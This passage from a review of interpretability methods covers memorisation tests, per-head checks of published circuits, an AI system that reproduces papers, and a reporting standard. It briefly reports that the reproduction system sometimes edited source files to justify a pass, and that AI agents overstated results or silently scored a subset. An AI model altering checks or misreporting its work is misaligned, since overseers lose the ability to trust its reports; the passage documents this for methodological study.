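Memory could also have explained the systems' success. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any results, it listed the heads and their roles. It did not recognise the entity-tracking study, but it guessed an algorithm broadly similar to the study's from one example prompt. The researchers therefore mixed increasing amounts of scrambled data into the results for the IOI task. Both systems did much worse once the scrambled share exceeded 70 per cent, so memory can't explain all of their success.

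The published explanations could also be wrong. Haklay and colleagues used 500 prompts to test the entity-tracking study's 40 Value Fetcher heads, which are supposed to find and copy the correct object. Only 12 attended most strongly to the correct object in at least half of the prompts, and one did so in 2 per cent. Five heads' outputs, when converted directly into token scores, ranked a wrong object first more than half the time.

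These heads may still belong in the circuit, because the original search chose them for their effect on the answer and not for fitting this description. The grouping also has some support. When Haklay and colleagues swapped weights between pairs of heads, heads in the same published group were more interchangeable than heads grouped at random. But a description that fits a group on average can be wrong for many of its members, so a claim about what each head does needs a test of each head. (Prakash is an author of both studies.)

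### Checking papers by running their code

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI system that reads interpretability research, runs its code and tries to reproduce the results. They applied it to 30 projects. More than 90 per cent had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80 per cent had at least one failure of coherence, such as a conclusion that did not follow from the results. In 80 per cent of the projects, the main results lacked an adequate measure of uncertainty or significance.

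We shouldn't read these as failure rates for published papers. AI agents produced 20 of the 30 projects, and all 20 failed the check on uncertainty, compared with four of the ten written by people. A project that failed a check in any of three runs was counted as failing it. The reproducibility checks also covered redundant code, on which human reviewers agreed with the system in only 30 to 40 per cent of cases.

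One AI agent claimed that its circuit was important even though, in its own comparison, removing the circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components. Another computed its score from the first 20 examples without saying so, and the score rose from 0.66 to 0.72 on the full dataset. One human-written project lacked the code for two of the analyses in its paper.

Three of the researchers also reviewed the projects, one person per project, and found 87 failures. The system found 67 of these and another 51 that the reviewers had missed. In early runs the system sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access to them. *Mechanist* (2026), which compares AI systems at reproducing 16 interpretability papers, gives another reason to keep human reviewers. Human experts saw larger differences in quality between the systems than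 a language model did, perhaps because the experts notice subtler errors in method.

### A short reporting standard

Published guidance recommends reporting some of what a reader needs to judge a localisation claim. The items marked "inference" are based instead on cases where omitting them misled someone or could have.

| What to report | Error it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The claim and the rival explanations it excludes | Evidence for one claim passes for evidence for another | Guidance: Lin and Liu; *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* |
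| The candidate set, for the search and for the random draws | The result depends on an unstated choice of components | Inference |
| Matching rules, and what remains unmatched | An effect of layer or size looks like an effect of the component's role | Guidance for steering: Eftekharizadeh. Inference for components |
| Replacement values | A different value would reverse the ranking | Guidance: *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* |
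| Number of random draws | The p-value cannot reach the threshold | Inference |
| The full distribution of random scores, and the spread between repeated searches | An average hides random sets that do as well, or one lucky search | Guidance for repeated searches: Méloux and colleagues. Inference for random scores |
| The strongest cheap rival, equally tuned | A costly method gets credit for what a simple ranking also finds | Inference |
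| Scores on held-out prompts | Lucky selection looks like performance | Guidance: *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* |
| Failed attempts, including other settings | The best of many tries looks like the only one | Guidance for the number of tests: *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*. Inference for the rest |

A short report on the invented ten-head example might state that ten of the model's 144 heads keep 85 per cent of its above-chance accuracy on 1,000 new prompts when averages replace the other heads' outputs. The researcher tried 20 circuits and chose this one on separate prompts. Of 1,999 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer, three did as well, which gives p = 0.002 against a threshold of 0.0025, and a plot shows all the scores. The ten heads with the largest activations kept 82.5 per cent. The researcher therefore claims that the ten heads are sufficient,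 but not that the search beats the simple ranking or that no other heads can do the task.
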